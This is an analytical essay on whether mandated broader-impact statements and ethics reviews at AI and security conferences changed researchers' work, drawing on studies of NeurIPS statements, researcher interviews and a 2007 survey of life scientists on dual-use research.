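# Did Mandated Impact Statements and Review Boards Change What AI Researchers Build?

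## What the rules require and what would count as a change

Since 2020 the organisers of the main artificial intelligence (AI) conferences have asked researchers to write about how their work might harm people, and have sent some papers to reviewers who look for such harm. AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, after peer review, in which other researchers judge each submission. Funders, universities and companies have adopted similar requirements, and biology has had rules for dangerous research since the early 2000s.

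The rules mainly require impact statements and ethics reviews. In an impact statement, authors describe the possible good and bad effects of their work on society. An ethics review examines a project or paper for possible harm, separately from any judgment of its technical quality. A review is binding if it can stop the work, its funding, its publication or its release, and advisory if the researchers or the company may ignore its conclusions. Whether these requirements have changed what researchers study, build and release, or mainly what they write, depends on what the rules demand and what one counts as a change.

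### What institutional review boards leave out

Universities had ethics committees long before AI conferences did. An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it begins. In the United States, these boards work under a federal regulation called the Common Rule. The US health department's *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) covers research that a federal agency conducts or supports, so a company that pays for its own AI research will often fall outside the rule.

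Under the regulation, the board weighs the risks to subjects against the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge. It should not consider the long-range effects of applying that knowledge, such as effects on public policy. If a laboratory films fifty volunteers to train software that recognises people by their walk, the board will ask whether the volunteers consented and how the laboratory stores the footage. Its remit does not include what happens to protesters if a police force later buys the software. Much AI research involves no human subjects as the regulation defines them, so it never comes before a board.

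### The 2018 proposal

In 2018, members of the Future of Computing Academy proposed the best-known plan for closing this gap. The academy was a group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the field's largest professional society. In *It's Time to Do Something*, a later reissue of the proposal, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) argued that computer scientists habitually promoted the benefits of their work without mentioning its harms. They proposed a small change to peer review, in which reviewers would insist that papers and grant proposals discuss all reasonable impacts, both positive and negative, and support the discussion with citations. They suggested, as a first test of what is "reasonable", that authors address any relevant harm that had already received significant media coverage.

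Hecht and colleagues wanted reviewers to be very critical of grant proposals likely to do more harm than good, since taxpayers have no duty to fund them, but thought papers of the same kind should still be published. Researchers who wrote such papers would face pressure later, when universities considered a record of choosing harmful projects in decisions on jobs, tenure and promotion. Hecht and colleagues expected researchers to respond by changing the technology itself. In one of their examples, the inventor of a system for farming out small online tasks would ideally redesign it so that it no longer encouraged very low pay. They also foresaw boilerplate, stock text that would fit almost any paper and commit its authors to nothing, but thought even that would be better than silence.

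### The conference rules, 2020 to 2026

In 2020, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in AI, began requiring every submission to include a section on the work's broader impact, including "possible societal consequences—both positive and negative" (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021, *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*). Researchers submitting very theoretical work could write that the question did not apply. Reviewers were to check whether the section was adequate, but the organisers would not reject a paper because of the section alone. Reviewers could also raise an ethics flag to request that a paper be examined on ethical grounds.

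The compulsory section lasted one year. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced it with a checklist and a set of ethics guidelines. On the 2023 checklist, authors had to say whether they had discussed potential negative societal impacts, "if appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper", and could answer yes, no or not applicable. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman quoted this item in a 2024 blog post, *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*.

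That arrangement is still broadly in place. In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) requires the checklist but not a separate section on broader impacts. Authors should still consider possible harms and may discuss them anywhere in the paper, within the page limit. NeurIPS reminds reviewers that a "no" on the checklist is typically not grounds for rejection and that candour about harm should be rewarded. If a paper omits the checklist, however, NeurIPS rejects it without review, a step known as desk rejection.

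NeurIPS backs its checklist with a code of ethics that has a few outright prohibitions, such as on research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. Most of the code lists things that researchers "should consider". If a reviewer flags a possible violation, ethics reviewers comment on the paper and suggest ways to reduce the harm. They cannot reject the paper, but the program chairs, who run the selection, can do so in extreme cases. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive, and says that authors whose papers the committee rejected on these grounds in the past received guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

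The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) kept the separate statement but made it very easy to write. Every 2026 paper must include a broader impact section, but authors may copy a two-sentence text word for word when the consequences are those "well established when advancing the field of machine learning". Authors who use this text acknowledge many potential consequences without naming any. ICML warns that if a reviewer later flags the paper, the ethics committee will see that the authors chose the stock text. The chairs have the same reserve power as at NeurIPS.

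The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) asks for less. For its 2027 meeting, with papers due in September 2026, ICLR recommends an ethics statement of up to a page where a paper raises ethical questions. On ethics, it requires only that authors read, follow and acknowledge its code of ethics. The only statement it requires from everyone is about the use of AI tools. The code allows ICLR to bar authors from presenting work that violates it.

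Computer security has gone further, partly because its scandals concerned harm done during the research. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, a 2026 study by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues of the four leading security conferences, cites two. In the 2015 Encore project, researchers measured internet censorship in a way that raised fears for users in repressive countries. In the "hypocrite commits" affair, University of Minnesota researchers deliberately submitted flawed code to the Linux operating system without asking its maintainers. The USENIX Security Symposium required an ethics section in papers submitted for its 2025 meeting. The rule surprised many authors, and over 20% of submissions in the first cycle were rejected, mainly because the section was missing.

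For 2026, USENIX (2025) kept the requirement as a separate appendix. According to its instructions for accepted papers, authors had to consider the parties the research could affect or justify another approach. They also had to sign three declarations, one of which covered the team's plans after publication. In the call for 2027, whose first deadline fell in August 2026, USENIX made the appendix optional, though still strongly encouraged, and listed this first among its main changes.

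| Conference | What authors must supply | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Checklist with a question on societal impact; no separate section | At submission; main ethics review in July 2026 | Desk rejection if the checklist is missing; chairs may reject on ethical grounds in extreme cases |
| ICML 2026 | Impact statement; stock text allowed | At submission, January 2026 | Chairs may reject on ethical grounds in extreme cases |
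| ICLR 2027 | Acknowledgement of the code of ethics; ethics statement optional | At submission, September 2026 | Conference may refuse work that violates the code |
| USENIX Security 2026 | Ethics appendix and three declarations | At submission | Desk rejection if missing or inadequate, at the chairs' discretion |
| USENIX Security 2027 | Nothing compulsory on ethics; appendix encouraged | At submission, August 2026 or January 2027 | Committee may reject on ethical grounds |

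All of these rules take effect when authors submit a finished paper. Prunkl and colleagues compared the 2020 NeurIPS rule with IRBs, the ethics checks of several ACM conferences and the impact criteria of research funders such as the US National Science Foundation. IRBs act early but look only at harm from the research process. NeurIPS asked about broad harms, but only once the paper was finished. Funders act early and look at society at large, but their wording invites applicants to list benefits. Prunkl and colleagues describe one exception, an experiment in which a British research council asked nanoscientists applying for grants to list possible risks, including harm to society, before the work began. None of the applicants addressed future effects on society.

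### How biology's rules differ

Biology has standing rules that address possible misuse before research begins. Their central category is dual-use research of concern (DURC), meaning life-science research that someone could readily misapply to do serious harm. For example, a study of how a flu virus might spread more easily between mammals could help health officials prepare for a pandemic, but it could also help someone start one. The US government applies its controls to funding and laboratories as well as to the resulting papers. Agencies screen proposals before funding them, universities that take the money must review certain projects while the work is under way, and separate laws limit who may hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. Reviewers at these stages can ask researchers to change an experiment or not to do it. A conference can only decline a paper after the experiment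 has taken place, and AI researchers can post a declined paper online the same day.

### Five levels of change

A hypothetical project shows how many things "change" could mean. A university group plans to copy two million photographs of faces from public social-media profiles without asking the people in them. It will label each face by gender, ethnic group and mood, then release the collection so anyone can train face-analysis software on it. Reviewers would have grounds to flag the resulting paper. Under the NeurIPS code, authors should obtain explicit consent for datasets of real people or explain why they could not. ICML's *Research Ethics* notes that European law bans AI systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately copying images from the internet.

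The lowest level is *no change*. The group pastes in ICML's stock text and releases everything as planned. The two added sentences don't count as a change because they would fit equally well in a paper on weather forecasting.

A change of *wording* means that the authors say something about their specific project. If they are releasing photographs of people labelled by ethnicity, they might warn that a government could use the labels to single out a minority, or admit that the collection contains few old people. The photographs, labels and download link stay the same.

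At the level of *procedures or release*, the group does the same research but handles the results differently. It might share the data only with researchers who sign an agreement, add a licence term that forbids surveillance, delete photographs on request or decide not to release the trained model.

A change of *methods* alters the research itself but not its goal. The group still builds a face-analysis dataset, but it pays volunteers who agree to have their pictures included, drops the ethnic labels and tests whether the software makes more mistakes on darker skin.

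The last level is *choice of project*. The group abandons the dataset and studies something else, perhaps the error rates of face-analysis products already on sale. It may also never start the dataset, because someone raised the objection at a planning meeting.

The scale measures how far into the research a change reaches, not how much harm it prevents. If the danger is that strangers will get hold of a model, withholding it may do more good than any change to the method. A deeper change isn't always an improvement either, since a group that drops a project may drop something useful. But deeper changes do take more work. Once a paper is ready for submission, adding a paragraph takes an hour, while collecting a new set of photographs might take a year. Rules that apply at submission are therefore likely to change wording or release far more often than method or project. Hullman's list of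 the weaknesses of impact statements includes the related point that technology researchers have no established process for thinking about ethics while they can still choose a different direction.

### The problem of attribution

Suppose the group replaces its copied photographs with pictures of consenting volunteers, as an ethics reviewer had asked. The reviewer may have caused the change, but so may a university lawyer who had read the European ban, a social-media company that threatened to sue, or a doctoral student who had been uneasy from the start. We can credit the rule only if we know what the group would have done without it, and a published paper seldom contains that information.

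Trends across many papers present the same difficulty. Hantke and colleagues searched papers from the four security conferences between 2000 and 2024 for ethical vocabulary, and warned against reading too much into the count. It might rise only because fields with an older habit of discussing ethics, such as the study of how people use security tools, supplied a larger share of the papers. Conferences also copy one another, and authors respond to new guidance with a delay, so it is hard to tie a rise to any one event. They left out 2025 because USENIX had by then made a discussion of ethics compulsory, so including one revealed very little about the author. Before that, authors who wrote about ethics had chosen to do so or had perhaps responded to a reviewer.

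Abandoned projects are even harder to study because they leave no paper. If a rule works mainly by discouraging people from starting harmful work, a survey of published papers will miss its largest effect. Looking only at a conference's records can also make a rule seem more effective than it is, because a group whose paper is rejected may publish the same dataset elsewhere. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR all let authors post a paper publicly before or during review, so the dataset may be circulating before any ethics reviewer reads about it.

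A reader who commented on Hullman's post proposed excusing a random half of NeurIPS papers from the statement and checking a year later whether their effects on society were any worse. Random assignment would control for the lawyers and the uneasy students, since both halves would have about the same number of them. But few papers have a measurable effect on society within a year. And if the organisers assigned papers at submission, the trial could detect changes in wording and perhaps in release, but hardly any change in choice of project, because both halves would already have finished their research. A fair test of the deeper levels would have to assign researchers before they chose what to work on.

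### Four aims

People who defend these rules want different things from them. One aim is *reflection*, which means that researchers think about consequences they would otherwise have ignored. Another is *disclosure*, which gives readers, officials and other scientists information about risks that authors are well placed to see. *Filtering* keeps some work from being funded, published or released. *Redirection* moves researchers towards less harmful methods and projects. Prunkl and colleagues hoped mostly for reflection and disclosure, with redirection to follow as researchers who had learned to think about impact chose different agendas. Hecht and colleagues wanted disclosure and redirection, and expressly rejected filtering for papers. The security researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed spoke of raising awareness (reflection) and preventing the publication of unethical work (filtering).

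A rule can serve one of these aims and fail another. The face-dataset group might disclose the risk of misuse in a frank and informative paragraph but release the photographs anyway, so the rule would not have redirected its work. It might reflect on the ethics for a month and then paste in the stock text, so readers would never learn of the discussion. If a conference rejects the paper, the rule has filtered it out there, but the data may already be online.

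The aims can also conflict. Some of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees warned that heavier regulation would encourage mere compliance, with authors having a language model write the ethics section instead of thinking it through. Requiring the section would then get more written about ethics but reduce how much authors think about it. Prunkl and colleagues worried that a statement written at the end of a project would teach researchers to treat ethics as a box to tick. They pointed to UK Research and Innovation, the British public funder, which dropped a separate impact section from its grant applications because it wanted applicants to consider impact as part of the project itself.

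## What authors wrote in their impact statements

Most of the evidence on these rules comes from the text that authors wrote to satisfy them. Impact statements are public, so anyone can collect and classify them. They show fairly clearly whether a rule changed the wording of papers. They sometimes also give some evidence of changes beyond wording, because a few authors describe a safeguard they added or explain why they kept their code private.

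### The compulsory statements of 2020

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the broader impact sections of all 1,898 papers in the 2020 NeurIPS proceedings. They used software to measure length and count words, and they read the 361 statements of 60 words or fewer to find authors who had in effect declined to write one, as NeurIPS allowed for very theoretical work. They counted 185 opt-outs, or 10% of papers. These included 45 of 74 ambiguous statements, which they judged to be opt-outs. In some of the ambiguous cases, authors implied that the question did not apply to them and then mentioned a practical application. The share would have been 7% if none of the 74 had counted as opt-outs and 11% if all of them had.

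Most authors who wrote something kept it to a short paragraph. Across all the papers, the average length was 169 words and the median was 138. The shortest statements were just "Not applicable". The longest was 4,337 words, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT.

Opt-out rates varied much more by field than by type of employer. Authors opted out in about a quarter of papers in theory and in optimisation, against 2% in applications and 1% in the social aspects of machine learning. The rate was 11% for purely academic papers, 9% for collaborations with industry and 7% for purely industrial papers, though the last figure rests on only eight opt-outs. Statements from US institutions alone averaged 182 words and those from Chinese institutions 135, a gap that may partly reflect the effort of writing in English. Within applied work, statements were not consistently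 longer in fields with more obvious risks. They averaged 166 words in computer vision, the field that produced face recognition, and 223 in natural language processing (NLP), which deals with text, even without the GPT-3 paper.

NeurIPS had asked authors to discuss harms as well as benefits. To see whether they gave both equal attention, Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative", ignoring any that the author had negated. The average statement contained 4.6 positive words and 3.6 negative ones. Synonyms of "strength" outnumbered synonyms of "limitation" by about two to one. Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure. It could err in either direction, because an author can write that a method could help doctors find tumours, or warn of police surveillance, without using any of the counted words.

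Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) reached similar conclusions in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, after reading a sample of 300 statements from the same conference and sorting them by the themes they found. Some authors left out negative consequences, some declared that there were none, and others mentioned them only briefly. Some discussed only the effects on their own technical field. Bias was the most common issue, appearing in 24% of statements, followed by robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Only 10% mentioned the environment and 6% jobs. Hullman later wrote that many statements had been "fairly vacuous", with authors using words like "privacy" or "fairness" without engaging with research on either.

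The statements may have been poor partly because authors did not know what the section was for. Ashurst and colleagues found that some considered only entirely new effects, others considered only effects within about six months, and some followed the template's four bullet points almost mechanically. They also suspect that some authors confused the section with the broader-impacts sections in grant applications, whose instructions tend to stress benefits. The US National Science Foundation had been asking applicants for such a section for more than twenty years when NeurIPS adopted the phrase. Applicants competing for public money have good reason to describe benefits, such as better teaching or public outreach, but little reason to mention harms. Researchers used to writing those sections therefore had little practice in discussing harms, as NeurIPS wanted them to do.

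### When the statement became optional

When NeurIPS switched to a checklist in 2021, it only encouraged authors to discuss negative impacts, and most stopped writing about impact. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) searched 2,334 papers and their appendices for phrases such as "societal impact" and "negative impact", and found discussion of impact in 768 papers, or 33%.

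A search for set phrases can miss discussions of impact that use other words. Liu and colleagues therefore read a dozen of the 1,566 papers that their software had not flagged, and found no discussion of impact in any of them. A dozen is a small sample. If a fifth of the 1,566 had discussed impact in other words, a random dozen would still have included none of them about 7% of the time, and the true share of papers discussing impact would have been 46%. Even that is far below the previous year's 90%. The conference was the same and many of the authors must have been too, so the rule change is by far the most likely cause of the drop. The 2020 requirement evidently led authors to write a great deal that they would not have written voluntarily.

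The median length of a statement in the main body of a paper was 113 words in 2021, slightly less than in 2020. NeurIPS began counting the statement towards the page limit in 2021, although it gave authors an extra page for this and other new requirements. Some authors may have cut their statements to make room for results. This may have offset any increase in the median from reluctant authors, who wrote the shortest statements, being allowed to drop out.

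*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined papers from the 2024 meeting of the International Society for Music Information Retrieval (ISMIR), which gives authors an extra page for ethics. Only 37 of 133 papers used it. In six of those, authors reported only that an IRB had approved the project, and in two others they did not discuss the ethics of the work. In the remaining 29, they raised possible harms, most often copyright infringement (13 papers) and lost work for musicians (8).

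The conference on New Interfaces for Musical Expression (NIME) requires an ethics statement. Barnett and colleagues found that 49 of the 50 papers that mentioned AI or machine learning in 2024 and 2025 included one. But NIME asks about funding, conflicts of interest, consent and animal welfare, and most authors covered only those points, in a single paragraph. Some discussed wider ethical questions elsewhere in the paper, which a count of ethics statements would miss.

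| Papers | Rule | Share with a statement | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | Compulsory section; authors could write "not applicable" | 90% of 1,898 | Ashurst and colleagues |
| NeurIPS 2021 | Checklist; discussion encouraged | 33% of 2,334 | Liu and colleagues |
| ISMIR 2024 | Optional extra page | 28% of 133 | Barnett and colleagues |
| NIME 2024 and 2025, AI papers only | Compulsory; instructions mainly about the conduct of the research | 98% of 50 | Barnett and colleagues |

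These conferences differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but requiring statements clearly gets authors to write them. Two large NLP conferences, ACL and EMNLP, have also required papers to include a limitations section since 2022. *What Limits Us?* (2026) covers about 16,000 papers published under that rule. Only 95 lacked the section, and 50 of those discussed limitations elsewhere. Conferences can therefore get nearly all authors to include a required section, but the NIME papers suggest that authors will then write about whatever the instructions mention and little else.

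Barnett and colleagues also read 25 prominent papers on AI systems that generate music, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Thirteen of the 25 contained an ethics statement, and only two of those discussed copyright infringement, compared with 13 of the 29 substantive statements at ISMIR. Barnett and colleagues suggest that companies may be wary of even acknowledging the issue. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with authors avoiding harms that could expose their employer to a lawsuit. One of the two statements that discussed copyright came from the team behind a system called Moûsai, which had collected about 50,000 songs from Spotify. The team disclosed this, but used its statement largely to argue that the collection was legal.

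### Stock text and specific text

Authors who use ICML's stock text write that their paper aims to advance machine learning and that the work has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". But in its research ethics guidance, ICML says that papers on hiring algorithms should acknowledge the risk of bias and ideally test for it, and that papers on weapons should discuss the risks thoughtfully.

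Nobody appears to have published a count of the ICML papers that use the stock text, although its wording would be easy to search for. From 2026 the conference is publishing the original submission of every accepted paper alongside the final version, so researchers could find out how many authors started with the stock text and how many replaced it after a reviewer objected.

NeurIPS authors now give their shortest answers on the checklist. *Achieving Directional-Stationarity from a Single Random Direction Step* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of optimisation, answers "N/A" to the question about societal impacts, explaining that the work is theoretical and offering to add a discussion if the conference requires one. A theorem of this kind probably harms no one in particular, but the offer suggests that the authors see the discussion as a formatting requirement. *Bet Imaginatively, not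 Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, answers "No", explaining that it mentions a benefit, since its method could reduce p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until the result looks significant), but does not address any negative impacts. This answer is more candid than ICML's stock text but gives no more information about harm.

*APRES* (2026) contains a statement much more specific to its own research. The paper presents an AI system that rewrites scientific papers to increase their expected citations. Its authors warn that people could use the system to make weak work look important or to sway reviewers, and that it could make scientific writing more uniform. They add that citation counts favour large subfields and work in English.

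Many statements fall between these two kinds. Liu and colleagues quote a paper on clustering, the automatic sorting of data into groups. Its authors wrote that clustering methods in general can raise fairness and privacy problems, that theirs could too, and that they expected it to add no new ones. This passage would fit any clustering paper and is probably true, so a reader can't tell whether the authors thought it through or copied it.

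AI writing tools have made it even harder to infer effort from text. Nobody seems to have measured how many impact statements authors now write with AI, but indirect evidence suggests the number could be large. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, a 2025 dissertation, shows a steady rise in AI-assisted writing among more than a million scientific papers, especially those in computer science. Identifying individual AI-written statements would be difficult because detectors systematically mistake the prose of non-native English speakers for AI output, as the same dissertation shows.

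*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) examines a different kind of declaration, in which authors say how they used AI in their work. It covers 12,577 declarations from ICLR submissions and 1,290 from EMNLP papers, and reports identical text in unrelated papers. Authors evidently copy required declarations when they can. AI could instead make impact statements more specific to each paper. A language model that has read a paper's abstract can write a page about its particular risks in seconds, so a detailed and specific statement no longer shows that the authors thought about the subject. The NeurIPS statements from 2020 and 2021 don't have this problem, because authors wrote them before ChatGPT existed.

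### Who is supposed to prevent the harm

NeurIPS asked authors to discuss ways of reducing any harm they identified, but few proposed any. Liu and colleagues examined a random sample of 231 of the 768 statements from 2021. Authors proposed a way to reduce harm in 26 of them (11%) and had carried one out in five (2.2%).

More often, authors attributed the harm to other people. In 33 statements, they wrote about malicious users who might, for instance, produce fake videos or spy on people. In 41, they warned about using the method for the wrong task or outside the conditions it was designed for. In another 18, they said that theoretical work has no effect on society. Authors also left it to the practitioners who would apply the method, the whole subfield, or future research to prevent harm. They tended to ask practitioners for "caution" or "care" without explaining what that would involve.

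Two of the statements that Liu and colleagues quote show how much the proposals for reducing harm vary. One team planned to use its method with hospitals and warned that an attacker might recover private data about patients. It listed several technical settings that a hospital could use to reduce the risk. Another team warned that its algorithm could help someone identify minorities and discriminate against them, and wrote that "it should be ensured" that nobody could use the method for harmful purposes. It did not say who should ensure this or how.

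Leaving a problem to future research may also achieve little. *How the Future Works at SOUPS* (2024) traces the 129 suggestions for future work in papers from the 2019 meeting of SOUPS, a conference on the usability of security and privacy tools. Among 978 later publications that cited those papers, seven acknowledged acting on any of the suggestions, and together they carried out eight. Others may have acted on suggestions without acknowledging it, and the suggestions were ordinary research ideas unrelated to social harm. But if researchers seldom take up suggestions for interesting work, they are unlikely to take up vague requests to make someone else's method safe.

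Researchers also name harms without addressing them in work where the danger is much more direct. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, revised 2026) examined 54 papers on AI agents for penetration testing, which means trying to break into computer systems to find their weaknesses. These agents are dual-use, because criminals could use them to break into systems without the owner's permission. Happe and Cito drew up eleven questions from an established ethics framework for computer research and the 2026 rules of the main security conferences. Happe coded all the papers, two language models coded them again, and the two researchers settled the disagreements together.

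Of the 54 papers, 31 (57%) recognised the danger of misuse, but only eight (15%) contained a concrete measure against it, such as restricting access to the code or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. The share rises to about a third if generic security advice is counted. The discussion of safety mostly concerned the experiment itself, with 49 papers describing precautions that kept the agent under control while it ran.

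Authors who recognised the danger were more likely to offer at least generic advice (16 of 31, against 2 of the other 23). They also reported concrete measures more often (7 papers against 1), but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the papers predate the 2026 rules. Happe and Cito predict those rules may not close the gap, because authors can satisfy most of them by documenting the harm without reducing it.

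### From the text to the research

A commenter on Hullman's 2024 blog post asked for evidence that impact statements had done anything except pad papers with boilerplate. The commenter argued that even far more intrusive social experiments usually have little effect, so we should assume that this one had none. Hullman doubted that the statements were useful, but replied that her own studies "didn't exactly conclude they didn't work", which is a fair description of them. It is sensible to start by assuming that the statements didn't change researchers' methods or projects, but counting empty statements can't confirm this.

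A stock statement may be accurate. Theorists opted out far more often than people working on applications, as one would expect if authors were judging the risks honestly. Authors may also act on a concern without writing about it. In half of the 54 security papers, Happe and Cito found neither released code nor published prompts (the instructions that direct the agent). Only four of these papers said that the code had been withheld or restricted for safety reasons, and the other 23 didn't say whether it was available. Some of those 23 papers' authors may have worried about misuse and others may never have tidied up their code, but the papers don't show which. If an impact requirement had persuaded a few of them to keep a dangerous tool private, an analysis of statements would have found no effect.

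It is just as risky to infer from a thoughtful statement that researchers changed their project, because those who do more dangerous work have more to write about. Authors released code or prompts with 27 of the security papers, and in 19 of those they recognised the danger of misuse. They did so in only 12 of the 27 papers without such a release. Judging researchers by their statements would therefore favour the group that made its tools easiest to obtain. Releasing code also lets other researchers check the results and build defences, so the authors may have weighed the risks and benefits carefully before deciding to publish. Even so, most of those who recognised the danger did not keep their tools private.

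Even when authors describe a safeguard in their impact statement, the requirement to write one may not have prompted it. One of the five measures that Liu and colleagues counted as carried out was a faster algorithm, which its authors presented as a way to reduce the environmental harm of training large models. Machine learning researchers want faster algorithms anyway, because they save time and money. Its authors may well have designed this one for those reasons and noticed the environmental benefit when they wrote the statement.

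The GPT-3 paper is probably the best example of serious effort in the 2020 collection. It discusses misuse, fairness and energy use at length, and credits people who worked on threat analysis and on the effects on society. Ashurst and colleagues reasonably cite it as evidence that the requirement gave authors room for a thorough treatment. But OpenAI had trained the model before it submitted the paper. It had also published a discussion of possible misuse with an earlier model, GPT-2, in 2019, before NeurIPS required impact statements, so it might well have written much the same text without the rule.

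We learn more from comparing successive versions of a paper than from reading one finished statement. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of 446 papers that reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds. In 153 of them, the authors revised mainly the wording and left the methods and procedures in question unchanged.

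## What researchers say they changed

In surveys and interviews, researchers can describe decisions that don't show up in published papers, such as dropping a project or turning away a collaborator, and explain why they made them. But nobody checks their answers, and people asked about harm have a reason to sound careful.

### NeurIPS authors in 2020

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers in the year NeurIPS made impact statements compulsory. They circulated an anonymous online questionnaire through email lists, chat channels and social media. Thirty-seven respondents had submitted a paper to the conference.

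Of those 37, 31 had written the statement with their co-authors and without outside help. The vast majority had spent less than two hours on it. More than three quarters believed that the conference ignored the statements when it selected papers. Of all respondents, 56% disagreed that "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued the exercise, including one who wrote that it "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research".

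Abuhamad and Rheault do not report whether the exercise changed anyone's research. Spending two hours on it at the end of a project leaves little time to change anything beyond wording or release. The fifty volunteers were also a tiny share of the people behind more than 9,000 submissions, and those with strong feelings about the rule were probably the most likely to reply.

### Reacting to harm after it appears

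For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer science researchers at ten North American universities about how they deal with the unintended consequences of their work for society. Nine worked mainly in AI. All 20 said that researchers should consider such consequences, but none did so on their own initiative. They considered consequences in advance only when they had to, for example when writing a grant application, an IRB application or a conference ethics statement. Four said they spent no time on it at all.

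If researchers think about future harm only when they have to write about it, they might not think about it at all without the rule. This partly supports the requirements, but the interviewees called the statements "superficial". One said that researchers would consider social issues while writing the paper and not "when they are designing studies".

Researchers did change their work after something went wrong. Eighteen of the 20 interviewees had seen their work have unintended consequences, and 13 described how this affected later decisions. Five consulted experts, three adjusted the project, three found a new research direction and three ended a project or an idea (one person did two of these). One interviewee spent more time than planned on content moderation after some test users found material inappropriate. Another changed research topic after reading Reddit comments about a video of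 the project. These changes were much more substantial than adding a paragraph to a paper, but the researchers made them because of complaints. Do and colleagues describe no case in which a researcher credited an impact statement.

In at least one case, concern about harmful uses changed the choice of project before work began. A doctoral student recalled that an adviser had turned down a research idea for this reason in a private conversation. Other students also relied on their advisers to spot problems, but some junior faculty members felt no better prepared. One described feeling "incredibly ill-equipped to do anything useful about it".

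### Why researchers seldom act

The most familiar reason was pressure to publish. Researchers told Do and colleagues that thinking about consequences was extra work that slowed them down and brought no reward. They also lacked a method for doing it. Designers have made card decks and other tools to help people imagine how a technology might cause harm, but none of the interviewees reported using one.

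Several researchers believed that their IRB would catch any problem, and one said that unintended consequences fell "under the same jurisdiction". This belief is mistaken, because under US rules these boards should not consider long-range effects on society. It could also do harm, because researchers may take the board's approval to mean that someone has examined the wider risks.

Other interviewees thought their work was too well-intentioned or too obscure to cause trouble. One, whose research aimed to reduce an existing problem, saw no point in worrying about negative consequences. Another reasoned that people who wanted to mass-produce fake news probably wouldn't have used that team's model. The same researcher had worked on a computer vision project that made spying easier for the US National Security Agency, and had come to terms with it because "that is kind of why they were funding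 us".

Company researchers gave a different reason for leaving the problem to others. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024) interviewed 25 people with experience at 12 technology companies. Many believed that their research affected society only through their company's products. They often couldn't find out when or how product teams would use it, so they left those teams to deal with any harm. They also worked in organisations that put innovation and speed first. University researchers had told Do and colleagues that their prototypes were too far from the public to matter. Both groups expected someone else to deal with the harm later, as many researchers do in their impact statements.

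Some researchers may not see a harm even when an interviewer leads them towards it. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) includes interviews with researchers about the ideas of humanness they build into their technologies. After discussing those ideas, most participants (twelve) still believed that their work would not affect how users or other researchers viewed human communication.

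Deng and colleagues designed a template of 16 questions about a project's possible effects. Fifteen research interns at a large US technology company used it for a week on their current projects, 12 of which were at an early or middle stage. They spent an average of 81 minutes on it, probably not much more than many NeurIPS authors spent on their statements. Fourteen agreed it could help them draft an impact statement. At least eight said it had made their research more rigorous or suggested new directions. One intern, who was building a tool for blind people, had assumed the tool could do no harm, but then thought of some unintended consequences and planned to change the design.

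That is one planned change of method among 15 volunteers, and Deng and colleagues did not follow up with the interns to see whether it happened. Still, it suggests that structured questions can have more effect before a design is settled. Who reads the answers may matter too. One expert told Deng and colleagues that impact assessments at the expert's company improved drastically once researchers learned that managers and some executives would read them.

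The largest recent survey of AI researchers asked what they think about risks and responsibilities, not what they do about them. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from mid-2024, out of 99,516 people invited. When researchers named the one thing that most worried them about AI, they most often mentioned malicious use (10.6%) and misuse (9.9%). Many researchers can name a harm when asked, so ignorance alone is unlikely to explain why they seldom act.

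### Life scientists in 2007

Biology has much better data on what researchers say they did. The US National Research Council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009) reports a survey that the council ran with the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). They emailed 10,000 life scientists in the AAAS between August and October 2007. Of these, 1,570 completed the questionnaire and another 384 answered part of it.

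*Results of the Survey*, a chapter of the National Academies' report, found that 215 (16%) of the respondents currently doing research considered their work dual-use. Only 82 placed their work in one of seven categories that a government advisory board had singled out for possible special review, such as experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily. The chapter gives this share as 5%, but its counts come to 6%.

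The survey then asked whether scientists had changed how they conducted or managed research because they feared someone might use it for bioterrorism. Of the 1,744 who answered, 260 (15%) said they had made at least one of nine listed changes. Respondents could choose more than one change, and the table sorts them by level of change.

| Change | Scientists | Share | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited conversations about their research | 156 | 9% | Procedures or release |
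| Decided against collaborating with particular people | 72 | 4% | Procedures or release |
| Decided against a specific project or experiment | 69 | 4% | Choice of project |
| Decided against seeking funding for a project | 58 | 3% | Choice of project |
| Moved away from a research area | 49 | 3% | Choice of project |
| Modified a conference presentation | 40 | 2% | Wording or release |
| Modified a manuscript | 38 | 2% | Wording or release |
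| Decided against presenting at a conference | 31 | 2% | Procedures or release |
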